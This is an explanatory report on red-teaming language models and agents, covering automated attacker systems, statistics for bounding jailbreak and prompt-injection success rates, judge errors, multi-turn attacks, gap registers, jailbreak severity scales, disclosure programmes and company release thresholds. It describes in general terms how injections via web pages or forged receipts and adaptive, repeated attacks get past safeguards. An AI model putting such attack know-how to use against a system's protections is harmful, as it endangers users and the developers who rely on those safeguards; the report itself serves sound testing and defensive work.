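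One remedy is to reward variety directly. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers had an attacker model make several attempts in a row and rewarded it more if they differed. Its prompt injections were almost as varied as those from a model that was only prompted, without such training. But "different" is hard to define. In another study that Damianakis and Psounis describe, attackers learned to raise their variety scores by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant openings. Google avoids this problem by rewarding its red teamer for Gemini 4 for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings, but it hasn't published its list of techniques, so outsiders can't check the coverage.

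Another method is to set minimum requirements for variety and coverage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to six categories of failure, including data theft and misuse of tools. The automated system found 47 vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, while human experts with the same number of queries found 12. The comparison covered only one small model. A limit on queries also probably hinders a program less than a person, who may get more out of an hour of thinking between queries.

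In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded their attacker only for valid successes, but trained it against many different defenders that were learning at the same time. In early runs with one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of strategies. With several defenders, it had to find each one's weaknesses, and an attack that beat one often failed on another. In the scenarios of a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red teamers had. Wallace and colleagues don't conclude that it is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

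At Google, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, divided the search between two AI "experts". The Explore expert looks for combinations nobody has tested, and the Exploit expert repeats and extends attacks that seem promising. They count each working combination of consequence, injection method and environment as one vulnerability, which is close to counting cells by harm, class and surface. Against an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, they found:

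| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that compared only success rates would have preferred Exploit to Explore, and would have found less than a third as many vulnerabilities.

The choice of measure also changes which defence looks best. The defence PI-Guard cut ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another defence, MELON, cut it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis report that, in the same experiments, MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard removed 12.5%. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

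The variety of harms a team finds also depends on the attacking model. When He and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the attacker, its successes clustered on fewer kinds of harm. Their score for how evenly the successes were spread, where 1 means an even spread, fell from 0.90 to 0.59. A team that uses a cheaper attacker may therefore find many failures and still miss whole kinds of harm.

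GPT-Red, AutoPI and ASPIRE all have large gaps. GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks. AutoPI and ASPIRE test only prompt injection, in simulated workplaces. None of the three looks for outdated software components, sends forged tool calls to the permission check, or finds out whether programmers have stopped reviewing the assistant's code. Conventional security tools or people still have to do those tests.

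### Three calculations

A team can also use its own results to estimate what it may have missed. If an attack has the same chance p of succeeding on every try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The first two calculations below use this formula, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also use in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to explain why many published success rates mislead.

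The first is for a team whose attacks have all failed. If an attack's success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures, the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, but it can't say that the attack never works.

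This helps the team decide how many attempts each cell of the matrix needs. If the team spreads 300 tries over the nine mandatory cells, each cell gets about 33, and 33 failures only show that the attack success rate in that cell is below about 9%. Bringing all nine below 1% would take 2,700 tries without a single success. If the judge misses half of the real successes, the bound for each cell doubles, so the team would need even more tries.

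The second calculation shows how likely an attack with a low success rate is to work if the attacker keeps trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of working at least once in 100 tries. In 392 tries, a number Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published experiment, the chance is 98%. A 1% rate may be tolerable if the attacker needs a new account for each try, but it is much less tolerable if a program can keep sending the same request for hours.

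An average success rate of 1% can also come from very different situations. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through, 100 tries at each will get about 63% of them through. If one request in 100 always gets through and the rest never do, more tries won't get any others through. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests had a small chance of succeeding instead of almost none. A team therefore needs to record results for each request, not only the average.

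The third calculation, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next finding will belong to a new type of failure. If a team sorts 60 findings into types and six of the types contain only one finding each, that chance is about six in 60, or 10%. When many types have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up yet. *STADS* (2018) applies the method to software testing, treating types of program behaviour like species that a biologist is trying to count.

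The estimate depends on whether the team counts findings or tries. If the 60 findings took 6,000 tries, the chance that the next try will reveal a new type is only about six in 6,000, or 0.1%, compared with about 10% for the next finding. Both figures are correct, but 0.1% sounds far more reassuring. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its findings, since grouping similar failures together leaves fewer types with a single member and lowers the estimate. It doesn't measure how serious the next type will be.

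*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations a machine-learning system has never encountered to include those it has encountered too rarely to be reliable. The same caution makes sense for a matrix, because a cell with two failed attacks is formally tested, but by the first calculation the true success rate there could still be well over half.

### When the attacker learns

All three calculations assume that one try has no effect on the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the Good-Turing estimate for facts that occur only once in training data, specifies that the samples must be independent draws from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts breaks both parts of that condition, because each failure changes what they try next.

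Wallace and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving an attacker model a fixed number of queries to a defender. In one version the queries were independent, and in the other the attacker saw each result before writing the next query. The second attacker succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its advantage was greatest when that number was large. The chance of success therefore rose as the attacker learned, whereas the formula holds it constant. After 300 independent failures, a team has bounded the success rate of that way of attacking, but somebody who studied those failures might succeed on the next try. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

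Adaptation can also make a search look complete when it isn't. When AutoPI only reworked the standard injection, it found all 20 of its successful techniques within 100 attempts, and more than 400 further attempts added none. The full sweep had reached 24 techniques by the same point and went on to 31. A Good-Turing estimate will also be low if a search keeps returning to its successes, because few types will then appear only once. *STADS* limits its guarantee to errors within the testing tool's search space.

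The calculations are still useful for a fixed set of attacks that the team draws at random and repeats after each change to the system. They show whether the team ran enough tries to notice a failure that occurs at a given rate. For attackers who learn, the best available evidence is a separate test with an adaptive attacker, and the team should report how many attempts that attacker had. The inequality applies to that test as well.

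### Why success rates from different tests rarely compare

ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of its tests on AgentDojo, and AutoPI's full sweep broke 42.9% of the scenarios there. These figures don't show that ASPIRE is the stronger attacker, because ASPIRE's is the share of individual tests that worked, while AutoPI's is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 529 attempts worked. The two also attacked different models. ASPIRE chose its own harms and wrote the innocent user's request, whereas AutoPI had to use the benchmark's. That freedom also complicates He and colleagues' comparison of ASPIRE's 52.4% with at most 0.7% for rival methods, which had to work with fixed user tasks.

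Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial, where nobody would compare a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate.

Attempt budgets often break the first condition. In one published comparison on Llama 2, a method that varied the model's settings scored 89% and a well-known rival, GCG, scored 31%. But the first method had 392 answers per request and needed only one to be harmful, while GCG had one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreaks on that model, and the best scored 88%. The two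 studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but much of the apparent power of an elaborate jailbreak may come from repeated attempts.

The goals can differ as well. Those 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine gets a bad score for what may be acceptable behaviour.

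Judges cause errors that are harder to see. Suppose attacks on two models succeed half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it correctly flags 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks weaker only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on it. Using the same judge for both models doesn't prevent this, though many researchers treat it as enough for a fair comparison.

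In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges from this literature on the same 1,040 answers, which came from attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. A human reader counted 4.2% of the Llama 2 answers and 5.0% of the Llama 3 answers as successful attacks. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

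Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher attack success rate, 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. Most of the answers it wrongly flagged were refusals, many of them refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. When one judge scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

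Large differences between attacks still show up whichever judge is used. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters the model itself to suppress refusals, and all eight judges rated it more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Their human labels came from one person, and both models are old, so the exact error rates may not apply to current systems. But attacks on strong current models often succeed only a few per cent of the time, and at that level the choice of judge can easily matter more than the difference between two models. Comparing two such figures requires knowing the goals, the judge and its cut-off, and the number of attempts behind each.

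### Single messages and long conversations

OWASP advises testing single messages and long conversations separately. Published estimates of how much a team misses by testing only single messages vary widely. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports similar average success rates, 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations. But of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. On GPT-3.5, by contrast, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single message, and a third of the time the single message worked where the conversation failed. A team that tests only one format can therefore miss successful attacks even when the average success rates are similar.

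*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a much bigger gap, with 35% success for single messages and 86% over five turns. The paper attributes this to the gradual build-up of the conversation, but five turns also give the attacker five chances to succeed. If each request had a 35% chance on every try and the tries were independent, at least one of five separate messages would succeed in 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of cases. Repetition would probably achieve less than that because real requests differ in difficulty, but a fair test would still have to allow five tries with single messages.

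*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five multi-turn attacks under equal limits on turns, retries and strategies. The attacks' ranking changed substantially, and some lost much of their advantage when they had less room to search. The ranking changed again with a different judge. An attack's success depended most on how it wrote its prompts. *M2S* (2025) condensed whole conversations into single long prompts. These often worked as well as the originals or better, so at least some of these attacks' effectiveness comes from their content and doesn't require multiple turns.

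*MultiBreak* (2026) found that six-turn conversations succeeded more often than single messages in the categories of harm where single messages had succeeded least. After testing single messages, a team would be most likely to mark those categories as safe.

The clearest explanation for the disagreement comes from *APort Vault* (2026), which tested whether attackers could make an AI agent send payments it should not. Forged receipts, submitted as structured data, succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn ones. In the other five categories, single-turn attacks succeeded nine times in about 34,000 attempts and multi-turn attacks 18 times in about 33,000. Across all six categories, multi-turn attacks succeeded about 14 times as often as single-turn ones. Without the forged receipts, they succeeded about twice as often, an estimate based on only 27 successes.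 The 112 successes came from one technique in one cluster of sessions, in one line of business, so the ratio will not carry over to other products. For the coding assistant, it would make sense to try every mandatory attack in both formats with the same number of messages, and to report the results for each technique.

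## How are gaps and findings recorded, ranked and closed?

A gap register lists what a team tested, what it found and what it did not test, with an entry for each combination of attack class and surface. Without a register, a combination that nobody tested looks the same as one where every attack failed, since neither has any findings. The next team can also use the register to see which version of the system the results apply to and who has to fix each problem.

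### What goes into the register

Every entry needs a status. When the team knows of no successful attack, four are enough:

- Untested means that nobody has attacked the cell. The team still reports it, because an untested route into a system is, in OWASP's words, "a finding, not an assumption of safety".
- Partly tested means that the team has tried some attacks but hasn't reached the minimum it set beforehand. It may have sent single messages and no long conversations.
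- Tested without success means that the team reached the minimum and nothing worked. The entry should give the number of tries, because a few dozen failures prove little.
- Out of scope means that a named person decided not to test the cell and wrote down why.

Teams can easily mislabel cells as "out of scope" when they are untested because time ran out. Even a sound decision to exclude an attack may need to change later. OWASP advises testers to remove attacks whose risk the organisation would accept, but to keep them aside in case the context or the appetite for risk changes.

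Two entries for the coding assistant might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry 14 | Entry 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack class | Prompt injection | Memory poisoning |
| Surface | Web pages | Project files |
| System version | 2.3, with production model, tools and filters | 2.3 |
| Tester | In-house team with an automated attacker | None yet |
| Access | Could edit a web page and see each result | – |
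| Date | 3 November | – |
| Result | 12 successes in 300 tries (4%) | Untested: the test version kept no notes between sessions |
| Severity | High: leaks passwords | High (estimate): damage lasts into later sessions |
| Owner | Head of the browsing team | Head of the red team |
| Fix | New filter on web pages | Notes stay switched off until the test |
| Retest | Original attack 0 in 300; new variants 5 in 300 | First test due before notes go live |
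| Status | Open | Untested |

OWASP asks for the steps to repeat the attack and a reproduction rate, like the one in entry 14, instead of a single pass-or-fail result. It also tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to send attacks through the system's own interface so that its filters apply.

The access field helps readers interpret a failed attack. Failure by testers who could see every result is better evidence that the system resists the attack than failure by testers who had only a few guesses. Nobody has tested entry 22, but it has a severity, an owner and a deadline because without them the gap could easily remain open through several releases.

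Each entry describes one version of a model on one date, so it should be reopened for each new model, even when the attack is old and public. FAR.AI, a non-profit that attacks models' safeguards, reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

When the system gains a new tool, the team should reopen every entry where that tool increases the possible damage. For example, if the coding assistant can now send email, an injection that could only spoil a file before may now leak it. When a new attack is published, the team should reopen the entries for its class, including those marked "tested without success", because the testers had not tried that attack. If an outsider succeeds on an entry with that mark, the team should also doubt other entries it tested in the same way.

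### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Findings in a long register need to be ranked, but developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. Shortly before, the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, as CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working with Anthropic on the scale, according to Quartz (2026).

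Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
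| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | Much skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain measures the hacking expertise a jailbreak gives an attacker, and ease of weaponisation measures how little skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that takes great skill to operate but produces expert-level exploits would score high on capability gain and low on ease. If only some of the exploits work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

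The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0 ("informational"), however public or easy the technique is. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores, and the total corresponds to CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives a public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

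Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix it soon, or because it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, attackers would have gained something new, so the grader would have gone on to the other three axes. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the grader rates the same behavior CJS-0.

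Graders also need to be able to raise a level, as the example shows. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, even in 2021. Its total score might therefore look low for a flaw that put a huge number of servers at risk.

A CJS-0 finding still belongs in the register because the safeguard failed in both versions of the scenario. If the same jailbreak works on a more capable model next year, that model may find flaws that no scanner detects. The entry should also give the grading date and the tools used for comparison. The ban on lowering a level presumably applies only within one assessment, since otherwise Log4Shell's level could never have dropped to zero.

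### Other ways to score a finding

Computer security already has a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams, owns CVSS, and that the current version, 4.0, accounts for how exploitable a flaw is and its impact.

CVSS rates a software flaw, whereas CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. Log4Shell has a CVSS base score of 10, the maximum. The score hasn't fallen even though every scanner can now find the flaw, because an unpatched server is as vulnerable as before.

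Intigriti, a bug-bounty company, considers CVSS right for many security findings in AI systems but not for safety findings. For the coding assistant, CVSS would suit an ordinary software flaw in a tool, and CJS would suit a jailbreak that produces malware. CJS is a poor fit for an injection that steals the user's passwords, because the attacker gains data rather than hacking ability. OWASP's questions about how much an agent does on its own and whether anyone can undo the damage are more useful there.

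A published alternative puts more weight on how many models a jailbreak affects. The score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, is:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of developers affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

Each of the four terms runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a jailbreak works on every subject and gives the most dangerous answers possible, but affects only one of six developers and one of 12 models. It scores about 6.5 out of 10. If that one model is far more capable than the rest, 6.5 seems too low, since an attacker needs only the best model. CJS avoids this problem because it has no axis for the number of models affected. But a developer deciding whom to warn would want that number, so the register should record it separately.

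In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The Forum's backing could make different companies' grades easier to compare, but the companies would still be writing the scale used to grade jailbreaks of their own models.

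### Blocking a prompt and closing a class

In entry 14, the new filter stopped the original attack in all 300 tries, but new variants still got through five times, so the attack class remains open. Recording the two results separately keeps the remaining weakness visible.

A retest of the original attack needs enough tries to show that the fix made a difference. A developer who closes the entry after one refusal has almost no evidence that the fix worked. For example, if an attack worked 4% of the time before the fix and the fix did nothing, 20 tries would still all fail 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). The team needs about 75 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

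The team then has to vary the attack. OWASP suggests using synonyms, changing the formatting and encoding the text, and notes that many tools do this automatically. For the same reason, OWASP gives a system little credit for resisting simple variations when the possible damage is severe. A better retest covers the other surfaces too, and uses an adaptive attacker who knows about the fix.

The retest should also include ordinary tasks. A filter that blocked every web page would stop every injection on that surface, but it would make the assistant useless for looking up errors. If the team reruns a fixed set of harmless tasks after each fix, it can see whether the fix has made the assistant less useful.

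Many attack classes have no known fix, so a team often can't close one completely, but it can still reduce the damage. If an assistant can no longer send data to unfamiliar addresses, the model may follow a planted instruction without leaking passwords. OWASP also lets a team take monitoring into account. If a successful attack triggers an alert and somebody can respond in time, the organisation may decide to accept the risk. The entry should then give the remaining success rate and the name of the person who accepted the risk, instead of being marked "fixed".

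### When an outsider finds the jailbreak

A register can only include findings that reach the developer. In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI. The company's bounty programme excluded problems with models and referred people to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent screenshots there, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

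Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tell this story as part of a wider criticism of how developers handle jailbreak reports. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI. In August 2026, they found these routes for an outsider:

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber attacks with Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the researcher agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected developers |
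| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty | Anthropic must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bounty | OpenAI must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button and legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None stated |
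| Meta | No dedicated route | Vulnerability reporting excludes jailbreaks |

The two weapons bounties have broad confidentiality terms. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither set of terms clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. A researcher who won't sign, or whom the developer turns down, has no safe official route for reporting a weapons jailbreak.

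Some secrecy is reasonable, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, because criminals can use a jailbreak that a researcher publishes before the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's scale reflects this by giving a low discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret. The case for secrecy is weaker after the fix, but an old jailbreak may still work on the next version or on another company's model. That is also a reason to warn the other company, though the terms may prevent the researcher from doing so.

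Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want exceptions that let researchers share findings with governments and other affected developers. Computer security researchers long followed a similar practice, waiting a few months before publishing but remaining free to inform affected parties privately.

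They attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber programme to outside pressure after the government's intervention, since the company's weapons programme remains closed. The timing fits, but the two kinds of jailbreak also differ. A software company can patch a flaw that a jailbreak reveals, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once they are out. That justifies keeping the answers secret, but it less clearly justifies forbidding a researcher to say that a jailbreak existed and that the developer has fixed it.

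Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Google has a point about closing classes, because adaptive attackers have often beaten published defences. However, a developer needs reports so that it can block individual techniques while it works on the class. Google's feedback button lets users label an answer as unsafe but gives them no place to explain the method that produced it.

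The developers also decide how severe a report is, often using unpublished criteria. This gives them a conflict of interest, because admitting to a universal jailbreak makes their safeguards look bad. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would count in published statistics.

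Fear of lawsuits may be another reason for silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its models' risks could later help prove negligence. A gap register is such a record, so the same fear could discourage a company from keeping a candid one. There is little evidence that this has happened. In April 2026, OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that it ignored any report. An email could just as easily go unanswered because the safety team is understaffed.

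Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake because both work on finding jailbreaks. Still, the specific terms they quote support the main complaint about confidentiality. The complaint about grading depends more on their own experience.

### One report for several developers

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel (March 2025), summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a standard AI Flaw Report. The reporter lists the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates, and adds tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the reporter should also say how often relevant prompts produce bad answers. A developer could copy most of this into a gap register and add the owner, the fix and the retest.

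The proposal also asks developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules of engagement. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a broad reading could cover honest safety research. Developers would accept anonymous reports and extend their bounties beyond security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model often appears in others.

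*FLARE-AI* turns part of this plan into an open-source tool. Its makers examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. They found that people often don't know what to report or where, and that those who receive reports seldom share them. Someone who finds a flaw in several systems has to fill in a different form for each. With FLARE-AI, they answer one set of questions and the tool sends the report to several recipients.

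One of the recipients is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Its experts review the report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, as Carnegie Mellon's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains. A CVE number gives an outside finding a public record that no single developer controls.

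FLARE-AI cannot make a developer accept a report or fix the flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release in July, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. A researcher who used it that month to report a jailbreak affecting five developers could not assume that all five would receive the report.

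## What does a go/no-go release threshold decide in practice?

Once testers have filled in the gap register, someone has to decide whether to release the system. Several large developers publish frameworks for this decision. The frameworks include release thresholds, which are conditions set in advance for whether the company may release a model and with which restrictions.

The word "threshold" can refer to any of three decisions. The developer has to decide whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards (a capability threshold) and whether those safeguards are good enough (a safeguard threshold). Somebody then has to accept the risk that remains. These decisions are easy to confuse, even though crossing a capability threshold means a model is more dangerous, not better protected as it is when it meets a safeguard threshold. Red-team results mostly inform the decision about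 safeguards.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

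OpenAI describes these levels mostly in words. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target, or automate the work of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. One of the few numbers is in the Critical level for self-improvement, which a model reaches if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

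OpenAI decides in advance which automated test scores suggest that a model may have reached a level, but the framework doesn't give those scores, and reaching one isn't conclusive. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence and can ask for a deeper study, which may include expert red teaming or tests by outsiders. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it.

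OpenAI lists the ways the severe harm could happen and picks safeguards against each. For every safeguard, it chooses a measure and a pass mark, which it calls an "efficacy threshold". Possible measures include how often red teamers succeed with given resources, how long OpenAI takes to block a known jailbreak, and whether red teamers can open a certain number of accounts without detection. The framework gives no pass marks. The overall standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which the Safety Advisory Group also judges. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

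OpenAI used to check safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refused every test question would have looked safe even if a simple jailbreak could get it to answer.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The board is therefore the main check on a person who both accepts the risk and is responsible for the company's commercial success.

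OpenAI has third parties test a model's capabilities or safeguards if it thinks a release warrants this and good testers are available, but the framework doesn't require it to commission such tests or wait for their results. If an outside team found a universal jailbreak, the group would have a strong reason to hold the release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still uses for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

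### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, came closer to a fixed rule. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and set required protections for each, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

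Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, no longer contained a promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, relies mainly on Risk Reports, in which the company presents its evidence on capabilities and safeguards and argues what the overall level of risk is. The policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself, and an appendix contains commitments related to competitors. The policy also provides for outside review of Risk Reports and sets rules for choosing reviewers and giving them access. These reviewers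 check the company's reasoning rather than attacking the safeguards. A good reviewer might notice that an attack class was untested, but someone else would have to test it.

Anthropic also wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. The framework describes tiers of capability for cyber attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage by the AI itself or loss of control over it. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

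The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" in words. The company runs tests that should give a warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case before releasing it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether the argument is adequate.

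| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model need stronger safeguards? | Levels in words; test scores as indicators; judgement by the Safety Advisory Group | Judgement, argued in a Risk Report | Levels in words; test scores as early warnings |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | Pass marks for each safeguard, not in the framework; overall judgement | Judgement, argued in a Risk Report | Judgement, argued in a safety case |
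| Who accepts the remaining risk? | Chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 versions | Internal governance body |
| What role does outside evidence have? | Optional tests and expert opinions | Outside review of some Risk Reports | At the company's discretion |

None of these frameworks sets a public limit on the attack success rate. Anthropic comes closer by expecting Fable 5's safeguards to withstand days of expert attack, but this measures the attackers' effort rather than their success rate.

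### Averages and worst classes

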